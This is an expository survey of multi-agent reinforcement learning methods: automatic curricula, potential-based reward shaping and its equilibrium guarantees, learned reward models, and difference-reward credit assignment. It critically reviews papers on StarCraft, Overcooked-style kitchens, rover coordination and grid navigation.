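Sometimes the designer wants a team that can solve every task in a range. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces VACL for this purpose. A task φ is a set of starting positions and goals. The uniform distribution over all possible tasks is p(φ), and the distribution that the agents currently train on is q(φ). V(φ, π) is the value of policy π on task φ, which is roughly the success rate when the reward is 1 for success and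 0 for failure.

The aim is a high average V over p, but the agents collect experience only from q. Chen and colleagues therefore rewrite the average:

E_p[V] = E_q[V · p/q] ≥ E_q[V] + E_q[V · log(p/q)]

The inequality holds because x − 1 ≥ log x, with x = p/q. The first term on the right is the agents' success on the current curriculum, which ordinary reinforcement learning raises by improving the policy. The teacher raises the second term by changing the curriculum. If the agents succeed at every task in the curriculum, V is 1 and the second term equals −D_KL(q ‖ p), which is highest when the curriculum covers all tasks evenly. A task that the agents never solve has V = 0 and contributes nothing. The teacher should therefore expand the curriculum outwards from the tasks that the agents can already do.

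Optimising the second term exactly would take too much computation, so VACL approximates it with a procedure called task expansion:

1. Start with easy tasks, for example with an agent close to each landmark.
2. Train on a sample of the stored tasks and estimate the success rate on each. A task counts as solved above an upper threshold and as active between that and a lower one.
3. Take the tasks that have just become solved. Create new ones by shifting their positions away from those of other solved tasks and adding a little random noise.
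4. Discard impossible tasks, such as one with a landmark inside a wall, and add the rest to the active set.

Entity progression increases the number of agents from n to 2n by training on a mixture of both team sizes and gradually raising the share of the larger one. Chen and colleagues found that switching all at once caused a large drop in performance. When a task contained both agents and boxes, doubling the agents first and the boxes second worked much better than the reverse.

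In Simple-Spread, a team of 100 agents trained with VACL covered 98% of the landmarks. A team of 24 covered 97.6%, compared with the 57% that Long and colleagues had reported for EPC. The two methods differ in more than the curriculum, because EPC trains a separate policy for each agent and VACL trains one that all agents share. However, only EPC's agents had frequent rewards to guide them.

Chen and colleagues also used Lock-and-Return, in which agents must lock boxes and then return to where they started. With two agents and two boxes, VACL succeeded 97.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the best of four other methods after the same number of training steps.

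These results depend on details of the procedure. When Chen and colleagues created new tasks from active tasks instead of solved ones, training failed because too many of the new tasks were too hard for the agents. In a maze with narrow doors, new tasks made with random noise alone did not lead to a solution. Removing the check for impossible tasks reduced coverage in that maze from 97.2% to zero but made little difference in the open version.

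VACL assumes that more agents make a task harder, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' version of Simple-Spread. The two differ because Chen and colleagues add a landmark for each new agent, while Zhao and colleagues keep the number of landmarks fixed. A designer has to know whether adding agents makes the task harder or easier before using the number of agents to measure difficulty.

### Payoffs from past choices

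A teacher can also treat the tasks as a fixed menu and learn from experience which ones pay off. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines: the program repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's payoff. *Towards Skilled Population Curriculum for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds its teacher on Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm. In its basic form, Exp3 keeps a weight w for each of K tasks and picks task k with probability

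p_k = (1 − η) · w_k / Σ w_j + η / K

The second part gives every task some chance of selection. After task k yields a payoff r, the algorithm multiplies w_k by exp(η r / (K p_k)). Dividing by p_k makes up for how rarely the teacher tries some tasks. A payoff of 0.5 counts as 5 for a task with a 10% chance of selection, but as 1 for a task with a 50% chance.

Exp3 suits choosing tasks because it doesn't assume that payoffs stay the same. A task that is useless to beginners can become useful as they improve, then stop being useful once they have mastered it. The teacher in Skilled Population Curriculum is also contextual, meaning its choice depends on a description of the student's current policy.

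The student also differs from an ordinary MARL team because it can communicate in teams of any size and has a set of reusable skills. In the main test, five-a-side matches in Google Research Football, a better result than an ordinary team trained without a curriculum could therefore come from the student or from the teacher. An ablation avoids this problem by replacing the bandit with uniform sampling, in which every task is equally likely. The football test leaves out VACL, and ALP-GMM isn't among the paper's baselines, so the results don't show whether a bandit is a better teacher than either of them.

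The same paper found that in simpler two-dimensional tasks, training without a curriculum did about as well as VACL. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results, where VACL did far better than every other method. The benefit of VACL probably depends a lot on the exact task and how sparse the reward is.

### Win rate against stronger opponents

In a game with opponents, the teacher can change the opponent instead of the team. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in StarCraft, whose built-in opponent has ten difficulty levels. Researchers normally train and test at level 7. At levels 8 to 10, the opponent has unfair advantages, such as seeing the whole map.

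The teacher built by Jin and colleagues, FlexDiff, starts at level 5 and moves one level at a time. It tracks the win rate and the return over the last 20 evaluations of 32 episodes each. It raises the level if the team wins often, both measures are steady and their smoothed trend is upward. It lowers the level if the team wins too rarely or its return is falling faster and faster, but only if the smoothed trend is also downward. Jin and colleagues make promotion harder than demotion because a team that meets a strong enemy too early may lose what it has learned, whereas staying on an easy level too long only takes up time.

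Each change of level makes the critic's estimates out of date and wins rarer, so Jin and colleagues pair the teacher with a new way to assign credit. For agent i, they calculate

A_i = Q(s, u) − E[Q(s, (u_i′, u_−i))] − α D_KL(π_i ‖ π̄)

Q(s, u) is the estimated team value of joint action u in state s. The second term is the average value when agent i redraws its action u_i′ from its own policy and its teammates' actions stay fixed. The difference measures how much better or worse the agent's action was than its usual behaviour. The last term penalises the agent for departing from π̄, the team's average policy. Jin and colleagues call A_i the counterfactual group relative policy advantage (CGRPA) and add half of it to the value that QMIX learns for the agent's action.

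The full system had its largest lead in some of the hardest battles. In one, the team's three Stalkers (ranged units) and five Zealots (close-combat units) face three Stalkers and six Zealots. The system won about 40% of these battles after 5 million steps, roughly 30 percentage points more than QMIX. It also won about 40% of battles in which its 27 marines faced 30. In a battle that needs three types of unit with different jobs, it did no better than QMIX and worse than QPLEX, a more flexible successor to QMIX. The penalty for departing from the average policy discourages specialisation, which may partly explain this result, but Jin and colleagues didn't test that.

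It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the curriculum. Removing CGRPA and keeping FlexDiff lowered the final win rate from 80% to 68% in a battle of eight marines against nine, and in another battle the agents got worse as training went on. Jin and colleagues did not run the opposite ablation, with CGRPA and a fixed enemy. On some maps, their agents took more than 500,000 steps to start improving, compared with about 200,000 for the baselines.

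A 2026 paper on StarCraft, *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, replaces statistics like these with a vision-language model that assesses the agents' play and recommends the next task.

### Comparison with tasks picked at random

Uniform sampling needs no signal. If it works as well as a teacher, the benefit comes from training on a variety of tasks, and the teacher's choices add nothing. The table lists results from the studies that compared random tasks with an automatic curriculum.

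| | Target task only | Random tasks | Automatic curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gate, reward (Klink and colleagues) | 2.46 | 0.53 | 9.35 |
| Climbing a ramp into a room, success (Chen and colleagues) | not tested | 15.3% | 99.7% |
| Lock-and-Return, success (Chen and colleagues) | not tested | under 1% | 97.3% |
| Simple-Spread (Zhao and colleagues) | failed | good | good |
| Ten-player XOR (Zhao and colleagues) | failed | failed | solved |
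| SMACv2, five against five (Zhao and colleagues) | failed | fairly good | better |

Random tasks did well in Simple-Spread partly because Zhao and colleagues chose a helpful range. They drew the number of agents from a wide bell curve centred on eight but allowed no fewer than six, which gave an average of about 11. Most of these tasks were easier than the target, so the range built in the fact that larger teams help, which the self-paced methods had to learn. Random tasks failed in the XOR game, even though their range also favoured easier tasks.

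With the narrow gate, training on random tasks worked worse than using no curriculum. The more parameters the teacher can vary, the less likely a random task is to resemble the target. When Klink and colleagues let friction vary as well as the gate, the reward fell from 1.34 to 0.53 with random tasks and from 5.24 to 2.34 with ALP-GMM, but stayed at about 9 with their own method.

The choice of teacher mattered less when the target was a wide range of tasks. Klink and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to catch balls thrown from many distances and directions. With PPO, practising on the full range from the start gave a reward of about 22, while the automatic curricula gave 43 to 54.

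It is harder to tell whether the comparisons used equal training budgets. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps in Lock-and-Return, but if all the agents share a policy, a step with 11 agents provides 38% more experience than a step with eight and takes more computation. A curriculum that uses large teams more often therefore gets more training from the same number of steps. Jin and colleagues estimate that their method takes 8 to 15% longer to run than QMIX, but they did not measure this, and they leave a comparison at equal budgets to future work.

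The number of runs also varies, from 20 for Klink and colleagues to five for Jin and colleagues and three for Chen and colleagues. Three runs are enough to tell 97% from 5%, but not to rank methods that finish close together. Jin and colleagues report 85% confidence intervals, which are about a quarter narrower than the usual 95% intervals on the same data, so some of their smaller leads may be noise. Their experiments also lack a baseline that picks one of the ten enemy levels uniformly at random for each episode, which would show whether FlexDiff's rules do more than expose the agents to different opponents.

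## When does extra reward leave the game's solutions unchanged?

Where a curriculum changes the tasks, reward shaping changes the reward, so the behaviour that earns the most shaped reward may do badly on the task reward. Potential-based shaping is the standard way to avoid this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. When the agents move from state s to state s′, they receive the extra reward

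F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the learner uses.

### How the terms cancel

Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its discounted extra reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state.

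Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's set of optimal policies unchanged. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action doesn't change.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent can earn shaping reward by going in a circle, so the common explanation of the theorem, that it earns nothing this way, is slightly too strong. A circle of T steps that starts and ends in state s earns a shaping reward of (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero only if γ = 1 or Φ(s) = 0. With a potential of −10 and γ = 0.99, a two-step circle earns about 0.2. The agent still has no reason to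 go in circles, because any other policy from the same state also collects a total shaping reward of 10 in the long run.

### A cook who keeps picking up a dish

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a cook earns 3 points every time it picks up a dish. If it repeatedly picks up a dish and puts it back, it earns 3 points every two steps, or 1.5 a step. A soup with three ingredients earns 20 points for the delivery and 17 in extra reward (9 for the ingredients, 3 for the dish and 5 for lifting the soup out of the pot). If the soup takes 40 steps, its 37 points come to 0.925 a step, so the cook earns more by handling the dish than by making soup. Randløv and Alstrøm observed a failure of this kind in 1998, when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle.

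Now suppose the designer replaces the 3-point bonus with a potential of 3 while the cook holds a dish and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the dish earns 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 2.97. Putting it back one step later loses 3 points, which discounting reduces to 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, so the loop earns 0 in total.

Holding on to the dish doesn't help the cook either. Each step with the dish in hand earns 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03, and over an endless episode these losses, once discounted, add up to exactly the 2.97 that the cook gained. The cook receives the extra reward early, when it needs guidance, and later loses a slightly larger amount, which offsets the discounting. If carrying soup has a potential of 8, lifting the soup into the dish earns another 4.92, and delivering it subtracts 8 when the 20-point task reward arrives.

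JaxMARL's kitchen guards against the dish loop in another way, by giving the cook the 3 points only when a dish is needed. The designer has to anticipate a loop to write such a condition, whereas the potential form also covers loops that nobody has thought of.

### Games with several agents

In a game with several agents, the solutions to preserve are the Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves them. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2011), Lu, Schwartz and Givigi proved the same result by a different method and added a converse. Their theorem covers any Markov game, including teams with one shared reward and games in which the agents' rewards conflict.

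Each agent i can have its own potential Φᵢ. Agent i's extra reward adds up to −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever policies the agents follow, so shaping shifts its return by the same amount under every policy. If the agent can't gain by changing its policy in the original game, it can't gain by doing so in the shaped game, and vice versa. The two games therefore have the same equilibria. Lu and colleagues prove this one state at a time, by subtracting Φᵢ(s) from the value of every joint action and checking that the new values are correct for the shaped game.

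The cancellation doesn't depend on what the agents observe, although Lu and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full state. A designer can compute potentials from a simulator's full state during training, even if each robot later sees only its surroundings. Giving each agent its own potential also lets the designer reward each cook for its own progress without changing the equilibria of the team's game. Some methods build these potentials from estimates of each agent's contribution.

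### What "necessary" means

Lu and colleagues describe the potential form as both sufficient and necessary for preserving the equilibria. "Necessary" here means that if the extra reward does not have this form, there may be a game in which an equilibrium of the shaped version is not an equilibrium of the original. They don't claim that such a reward changes the equilibria of every game.

Lu and colleagues prove it by constructing such a game, with three states and only one agent whose choice matters. From the first state, that agent can go straight to the last state or detour through the middle one. Let Δ be the extra reward on the detour minus the extra reward on the direct route. They set the original reward to Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the detour. If Δ is positive, the agent should go straight under the original reward, but adding the extra reward makes the detour better by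 Δ − Δ/2 = Δ/2.

For example, a bonus of 3 for visiting the middle state makes Δ equal to 3. In the original game, the direct route is worth 1.5 and the detour is worth 0. The bonus raises the detour's value to 3, so the detour becomes the better route. If the direct route were worth 10, it would still be the better route with the same bonus.

So a bonus needs the potential form only if the guarantee must hold in every game. Overcooked's built-in bonuses may well be harmless in a particular kitchen, but the designer has to know a lot about that kitchen to be sure. Some guarantees cover wider classes of bonus but impose other restrictions. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 single-agent method by Forbes and colleagues that accepts bonuses of any form, provided the algorithm subtracts each one in full by the end of the episode.

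### Which equilibrium the learners reach

Potential-based shaping preserves both good and bad equilibria. In the climbing game, for example, two agents can earn 11 by both playing A but tend to settle for less. The game ends after one move, so every outcome is a final state with a potential of zero. Shaping therefore subtracts the same number, Φ(s₀), from all nine payoffs. Against a partner that picks at random, C still averages 10 points more than A for agent 1, and both agents still have a reason to move away from the best outcome.

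Longer games have the same problem. If the partner's policy is fixed, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the actions' ranking doesn't change. An agent that knows the exact values will therefore overgeneralise just as it would without shaping.

Shaping can still change how agents behave before their estimates are accurate. According to Bahrpeyma, Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping and a table that starts at zero learns in the same way as an unshaped Q-learner whose table starts at Φ(s). The two also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, for example by taking the action with the highest value except for occasional random moves. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at how good each state is.

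Depending on how well the potential is chosen, it leads the agents towards useful states early on or away from them. When several agents learn at once, each agent's early behaviour also determines what the others learn to expect from it, so the potential can affect which equilibrium they reach. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, note that potential-based shaping in multi-agent systems can help or hurt performance, depending on the task and the potential.

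In theory, the best potential is the true value of each state. Lu and colleagues show that if Φᵢ(s) equals agent i's expected return at equilibrium, the shaped value of every future state is zero, so the agent only has to compare immediate rewards. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train the agents, so in practice the potential is an approximation. If a game has several equilibria, each can have different values, so the designer also has to choose which equilibrium's values to approximate.

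### Potentials that depend on actions

*Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2021) used potentials to steer a team towards one solution. In its Cooperative Navigation task, N agents must cover N landmarks without colliding, and they earn a reward only when one of them reaches a landmark. Any assignment of agents to landmarks can solve the task, but agents that keep switching landmarks may never cover them all.

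Xiao and colleagues assigned a fixed landmark Lⱼ to each agent j and used the potential

φ = α exp(−β Σⱼ distance(agent j, Lⱼ))

where α and β are constants. The potential rises as the agents get closer to their own landmarks. It favours one of the N! possible assignments, even when another would be shorter from a particular starting position.

In a second version, the potential also depends on the agents' actions. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the angle between an agent's movement and the direction of its landmark. This gives more specific advice, but the simple argument for the single-agent theorem no longer applies. The shaped value of an action is now Q(s, a) − φ(s, a), so the amount subtracted varies between actions in the same state and is largest for the actions the designer recommends. The algorithm therefore has to add φ(s, a) back when it updates the policy. Xiao and colleagues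 also describe a form that compares the current potential with the previous one instead of the next, which doesn't need this correction.

They prove that training with this advice converges to a point where the slope of the original return with respect to each agent's policy parameters is small. The bound on the slope is proportional to the critic's error, so it is zero if the critic is exact. This guarantee is local, and a mediocre equilibrium can also be a point where no small change in one agent's policy helps. The proof assumes that the critic's estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas the experiments used the deep-learning algorithm MADDPG.

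The three tasks were Cooperative Navigation, catching a faster prey, and hiding the true target from an adversary. Both versions scored far higher than training on the sparse reward alone, and the version with the action penalty scored highest. In Cooperative Navigation, agents without advice didn't learn to cover even some of the landmarks. A method that spreads each episode's total reward evenly over its steps did worst on all three tasks. But Xiao and colleagues didn't test the same distance information as an ordinary bonus, so the results show that telling agents where to go helps but give little evidence about whether the potential form does.

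### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise a potential as training goes on, or let the algorithm learn it. Devlin and Kudenko extended their theorem to this case in 2012. If Φₖ is the potential in use at step k, the extra reward must be

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The algorithm uses the same version of a state's potential when the agent arrives in the state and when it leaves, so the two terms still cancel and the total remains −Φ₀(s₀).

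This affects how a designer can fade out a potential. Suppose the weight on the dish potential drops from 1 to 0.5 between the cook picking up the dish and putting it back. If the designer multiplies the whole extra reward by the current weight, the cook gains 2.97 and then loses 0.5 × 0.99 × 3 = 1.485, so the loop again yields a net gain. To fix this, Bahrpeyma applies the weight w to each potential separately, giving γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s). The cook then gains 1.485 and loses the same amount.

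The size of the error depends on how fast the weight changes. If the weight falls evenly to zero over five million steps, the faulty version earns the cook less than a millionth of a point per loop. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids even this error, because the potential is then fixed within each episode.

Learned potentials need more care. A natural choice is the learner's current estimate of each state's value, though some researchers use vision-language models to supply the potential instead. Many algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly. If the program recomputes the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the fixed form at that moment, but the stored rewards then change with every revision of the potential.

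In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into a changing potential and claimed that it preserved the optimal policies. Bahrpeyma reports that Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the method could change the optimal policies. In their tests, correcting the error removed much of the method's benefit.

### Where the conditions fail in practice

The end of an episode is easy to get wrong. If a kitchen episode stops after 40 steps and the designer doesn't set the final potential to zero, a cook holding a dish keeps 0.99⁴⁰ × 3, or about 2 points, of the extra reward. The cook then has a reason to end every episode holding a dish. Grześ showed in 2017 that nonzero final potentials can change the policy a learner converges to. A learned potential won't be zero at the end of an episode unless the designer forces it to be.

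The discount factor in the extra reward must also match the learner's. Ritz and colleagues broke this rule in most of their experiments, which simulated a factory where up to eight agents carry items between machines. They used γ = 1 for the shaping and 0.95 for the learners. With the same mismatch, a cook repeating the dish loop would gain 3 points and lose 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, for a net gain of 0.15 per loop instead of the original 3.

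Ritz and colleagues judged the practical effect negligible, based on an experiment in which both factors were 1 and the final potential was zero. This is weak evidence, because the experiment also introduced an emergency signal at which agents had to stop. The agents also had no reward for the task apart from changes in a potential that counted finished tasks, steps, collisions and other violations. With a potential of zero at the start and end and no discounting, these changes add up to zero for every policy, so the theorem can't explain why the agents learned to do the task.

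Neural networks raise a broader problem, because the theorems describe the game and not the algorithm that learns to play it. For example, adding a constant to every potential doesn't change which policies are optimal, but Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably affected how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning. A network may also generalise badly between states if the potential makes the values harder to fit. Meeting all the conditions rules out one cause of failure, but designers still need to test whether the agents learn the task.

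### Rewards that keep the same ranking

Potential-based shaping adds a known amount to the task reward, whereas *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the task reward with one that a neural network learns. Its theory relies on a different kind of equivalence, called total-order equivalence. Two reward functions are total-order equivalent if they rank every pair of trajectories in the same order, where a trajectory is the record of states and actions in an episode. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three trajectories are equivalent to scores of 1, 50 and 51.

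Memarian and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for a single agent in a deterministic environment, equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies. Abboud and Gal extend this result to several agents by fixing the policies of all but one. The remaining agent then faces a single-agent task, in which equivalent rewards give it the same best responses. If this holds for every agent and every choice of the others' policies, the Nash equilibria are also the same.

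The proof requires deterministic environments and treats the other agents' actions as fully determined by what has happened so far. If partners act at random, a reward change that keeps the ranking of outcomes can still change the best response. In the climbing game, raising the best payoff from 11 to 1,000 keeps the ranking, but it raises A's average payoff against a random partner from −6.33 to 323, so A replaces C as the best response. This change would help the agents find the best outcome, which potential-based shaping can't do once values are accurate. Other changes that keep the ranking would make that outcome harder to find, and the method doesn't control which kind it learns.

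ARMS works as follows:

1. Train the agents for a while on the current learned reward, which depends on an agent's own observation and action.
2. Store short segments of their behaviour.
3. Draw pairs of segments and check which one earned more of the original reward.
4. Adjust the reward network so that the better segment also gets the higher learned reward, then return to step 1.

For two segments with total learned rewards R₁ and R₂, the network's predicted probability that the first is better is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Training pushes this prediction towards the ranking given by the original reward. The theorem motivates the method but doesn't apply to it, because the match is approximate and the segments last only 16 steps.

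Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles, where each agent must reach a goal without colliding and then gets a new goal. A path planner marks a route to the goal, and an agent earns 0.01 for each marked point it reaches. To make the reward sparse, they held it back and delivered it every 20 steps. They compared ARMS to training on the sparse reward alone and to potential-based shaping that used the distance to the goal, measured in horizontal and vertical steps. The table shows results with IPPO, which works like MAPPO but without a central critic. The rewards are from the end of training, and the collisions are from separately trained agents on 50 new maps.

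| | No shaping | Potential-based | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, 8 agents | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| Reward, 16 agents | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| Reward, 32 agents | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |
| Reward, 16 agents, 30-step delay | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
| Collisions per step, 8 agents | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| Collisions per step, 16 agents | 2.88 | 2.96 | 1.96 |
| Collisions per step, 32 agents | 7.77 | 6.62 | 4.27 |

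ARMS had no advantage when the agents received the original reward at every step. When that reward was delayed, ARMS earned far more than potential-based shaping, which did only modestly better than no shaping. The choice of potential may be part of the reason. It was based on a distance that ignores obstacles, so an agent that has to walk around a wall loses extra reward even when it goes the right way. A potential based on the length of the planned route would have been a stronger competitor.

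The reward figures are also a poor measure of success, because the ARMS agents behind them almost never reached their goals. Eight agents together reached about half a goal per 256-step episode. Abboud and Gal explain that agents could collect the small reward half the time by moving back and forth. When they made the agents explore much more, the number of goals per episode rose to about 9 with eight agents, and from about 3 to 30 with 32 agents. With MAPPO and eight agents, the number of goals hardly changed.

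The collision figures are more convincing because they come from agents trained with more exploration, but agents that stay in a small area also collide less. Abboud and Gal conclude that ARMS agents complete tasks more often than the baselines do, although they report the number of goals reached only for ARMS.

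## How can each agent be rewarded for its own contribution?

Potential-based shaping does not separate an agent's contribution from its teammates', because the shaping terms cancel over an episode and leave each agent with the team reward. Other methods estimate each agent's contribution, mostly by comparing the actual result with the result if that agent had been absent or had acted differently.

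### Lazy agents

A team trained without a method for rewarding each agent's own contribution can end up with lazy agents, whether its members are game characters or language models. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao, 2023) attributes this to the shared reward, which also goes to agents that contribute nothing.

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe a second cause. They trained a single learner to control two agents. Once one agent had a useful policy, the other's exploration interfered with it and lowered the team reward, so the other agent stayed inactive. They compare this to two footballers whose reward in training is the number of goals their team scores. If the stronger player scores with 30% of shots and the weaker with 10%,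 the team loses 0.2 goals on average each time the weaker player shoots instead of leaving the shot to the stronger one. The weaker player therefore learns not to shoot and never improves.

Better credit assignment removes the first cause, because an agent that adds nothing then receives no reward. It doesn't remove the second, since the weaker player's shot really does lower the team's score by 0.2 goals. That player needs practice, such as a solo training stage, or a way to use what the stronger player has learned. Sunehag and colleagues let agents use each other's learning by sharing network weights between them, with a label for each agent's role where their jobs differ.

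### Difference rewards

The difference reward for agent i is

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where G is the team's score, z describes the states and actions of all the agents, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i. In a common variant, the designer replaces agent i's action with a default, such as standing still, instead of removing the agent.

Suppose a team of rovers scores 10 points for a site if at least two of them observe it.

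| Rovers at the site | Team's score | Score without one of them | Difference reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With three rovers at the site, each gets a reward of 0, because the team would still earn its 10 points if any one of them left. A team reward would give each of them 10. If two leave at once, the team loses its 10 points, but after only one leaves, the remaining two earn 10 each for staying.

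If its teammates' actions stay the same, an agent that raises its difference reward D_i raises the team's score G by the same amount, because the second term, G(z₋ᵢ), doesn't depend on what agent i does. The subtraction also removes noise, because points that other rovers earn at distant sites appear in both terms and cancel, however much they vary from one episode to the next.

In longer tasks, an agent's early actions can change where its teammates are later, so the second term of its difference reward may still depend on the agent. Suppose one rover is enough to observe a site, and a rover blocks a teammate's path to the site before observing it. If the program removes the blocker only from the final moment, no other rover is there, so the blocker earns the site's full value. If it had let the teammate through, both would have earned 0. The team gains nothing from the blocking. For this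 reason, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) warn in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that difference rewards must change the Nash equilibria of some games. This can't happen in a single-move game, because the teammates choose at the same time.

To compute G(z₋ᵢ), the program has to score a situation that never occurred. If the designer knows the formula for G and the full state, the program can easily leave one rover out and recalculate. If the score depends on how events unfold, the program needs a simulator that it can reset and rerun for each agent. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) note that neither StarCraft nor the real world allows this, and that a suitable default action can be hard to choose. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021) handle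 an unknown reward function by training a network to predict the reward and calculating the differences from its predictions.

### Rovers that need several partners

A lone rover at the site gets 0, the same as if it had stayed away, so its reward gives no indication that a partner would help. The problem grows with the number of partners required. If each of 30 rovers has a 5% chance of being at a particular site, the chance that at least one is there is 79%, but the chance that at least six are there is 0.3%.

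*Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems* (Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer, 2019) used curricula to overcome this problem. In the task for which it gives full results, 30 rovers start near the centre of a square area with eight sites around its edge, and a site counts only if six rovers are within range at once. The team's score for a site is the site's value divided by the closest distance any rover reaches during a successful observation.

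Two hand-designed curricula raise the difficulty in stages. The coupling curriculum increases the number of rovers a site requires: one for the first 250 generations of training, two for the next 250, then three, four and five for 500 each, and six from then on. The size curriculum always requires six rovers but starts with an area of size 10 and increases it by 10 every 500 generations, up to 50. In a small area, rovers that move almost at random are more likely to meet at a site.

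The rovers learn by evolution. Each rover has a population of 50 neural networks. The program scores each network by either the team reward or the difference reward, then selects and mutates networks to form the next generation. The table shows the final team score, averaged over 50 trials.

| | Team reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 0 | 0 |
| Coupling curriculum | 9 | 14.0 |
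| Size curriculum | 10 | 14 |

Without a curriculum, the difference reward was no better than the team reward, as expected from the lone-rover problem. Rockefeller and colleagues found that a curriculum improved the final score on every task, and that on most tasks the rovers did not learn without one.

The paper also reports that combining difference rewards with a curriculum improved performance by "up to 56%". It doesn't state which scores this compares, but the difference reward with the coupling curriculum scored 14.0, which is 56% more than the 9 scored by the team reward with the same curriculum. The figure therefore seems to measure the gain from replacing the team reward with the difference reward when both use a curriculum. With the size curriculum, that gain is 40%. The gain from adding a curriculum can't be given as a percentage because the score without one is zero.

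### Difference rewards with potentials

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways. The first, Counterfactual as Potential (CaP), keeps the team reward and uses the team's score without agent i as that agent's potential:

G + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = G(s₋ᵢ)

CaP preserves the Nash equilibria of the original game and needs no hand-written potential, but each agent's total reward still includes what its teammates earned.

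The second, Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP), adds a designer-written potential to the difference reward. It preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, but these may differ from the equilibria of the original game.

In the first test, 100 agents each choose one of five sections of a beach. A section with x agents scores x·exp(−x/7), which is highest at seven agents. Spreading the agents evenly gives a total of 5.7. The best arrangement puts seven agents in each of four sections and the other 72 in the fifth, for a total of 10.3. When the agents had one move per episode, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone.

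That speed-up is weak evidence of how DRiP performs in general, because the potential practically specified the solution. Each agent had a potential of 10 in its assigned section, and the assignments put 7, 7, 72, 7 and 7 agents in the five sections. The potential was also large compared with the difference reward, which is about −0.11 in a section with 20 people. Devlin and colleagues tried three other potentials, and one that favoured slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final score.

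The second test is more informative because the potential reveals less about the solution. Four agents start near the centre of a grid and look for four sites near the corners, which they can't observe from more than 10 cells away. The potential is the distance from the centre. On a 100 × 100 grid, DRiP scored 196% more than difference rewards alone, which did worse than rewarding each agent for its own observations. Difference rewards can measure what an agent adds at a site, but they don't help it find one.

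CaP beat the plain team reward in both versions of the beach task and on a smaller grid. CaP and DRiP together typically did worse than difference rewards alone. Devlin and colleagues attribute this to including the same information twice.

Ayvaz and colleagues use a version of CaP that accounts for rewards further in the future. Their agents are simulated cars that work together to make a self-driving car crash, so that engineers can find its weaknesses. The potential is a second network's estimate of the future reward that the other cars would earn if agent i disappeared. Ayvaz and colleagues report that this produced crashes more successfully than either individual or team rewards.

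### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA, introduced by Foerster and colleagues, makes a similar comparison but does not change the reward. The agents train on the team reward, and a central critic estimates the value of each joint action. To update agent i's policy, COMA takes the value of the joint action and subtracts the average value when agent i redraws only its own action. This average is the counterfactual baseline, and the difference is the agent's advantage. Jin and colleagues' method for StarCraft uses the same difference, along with a penalty.

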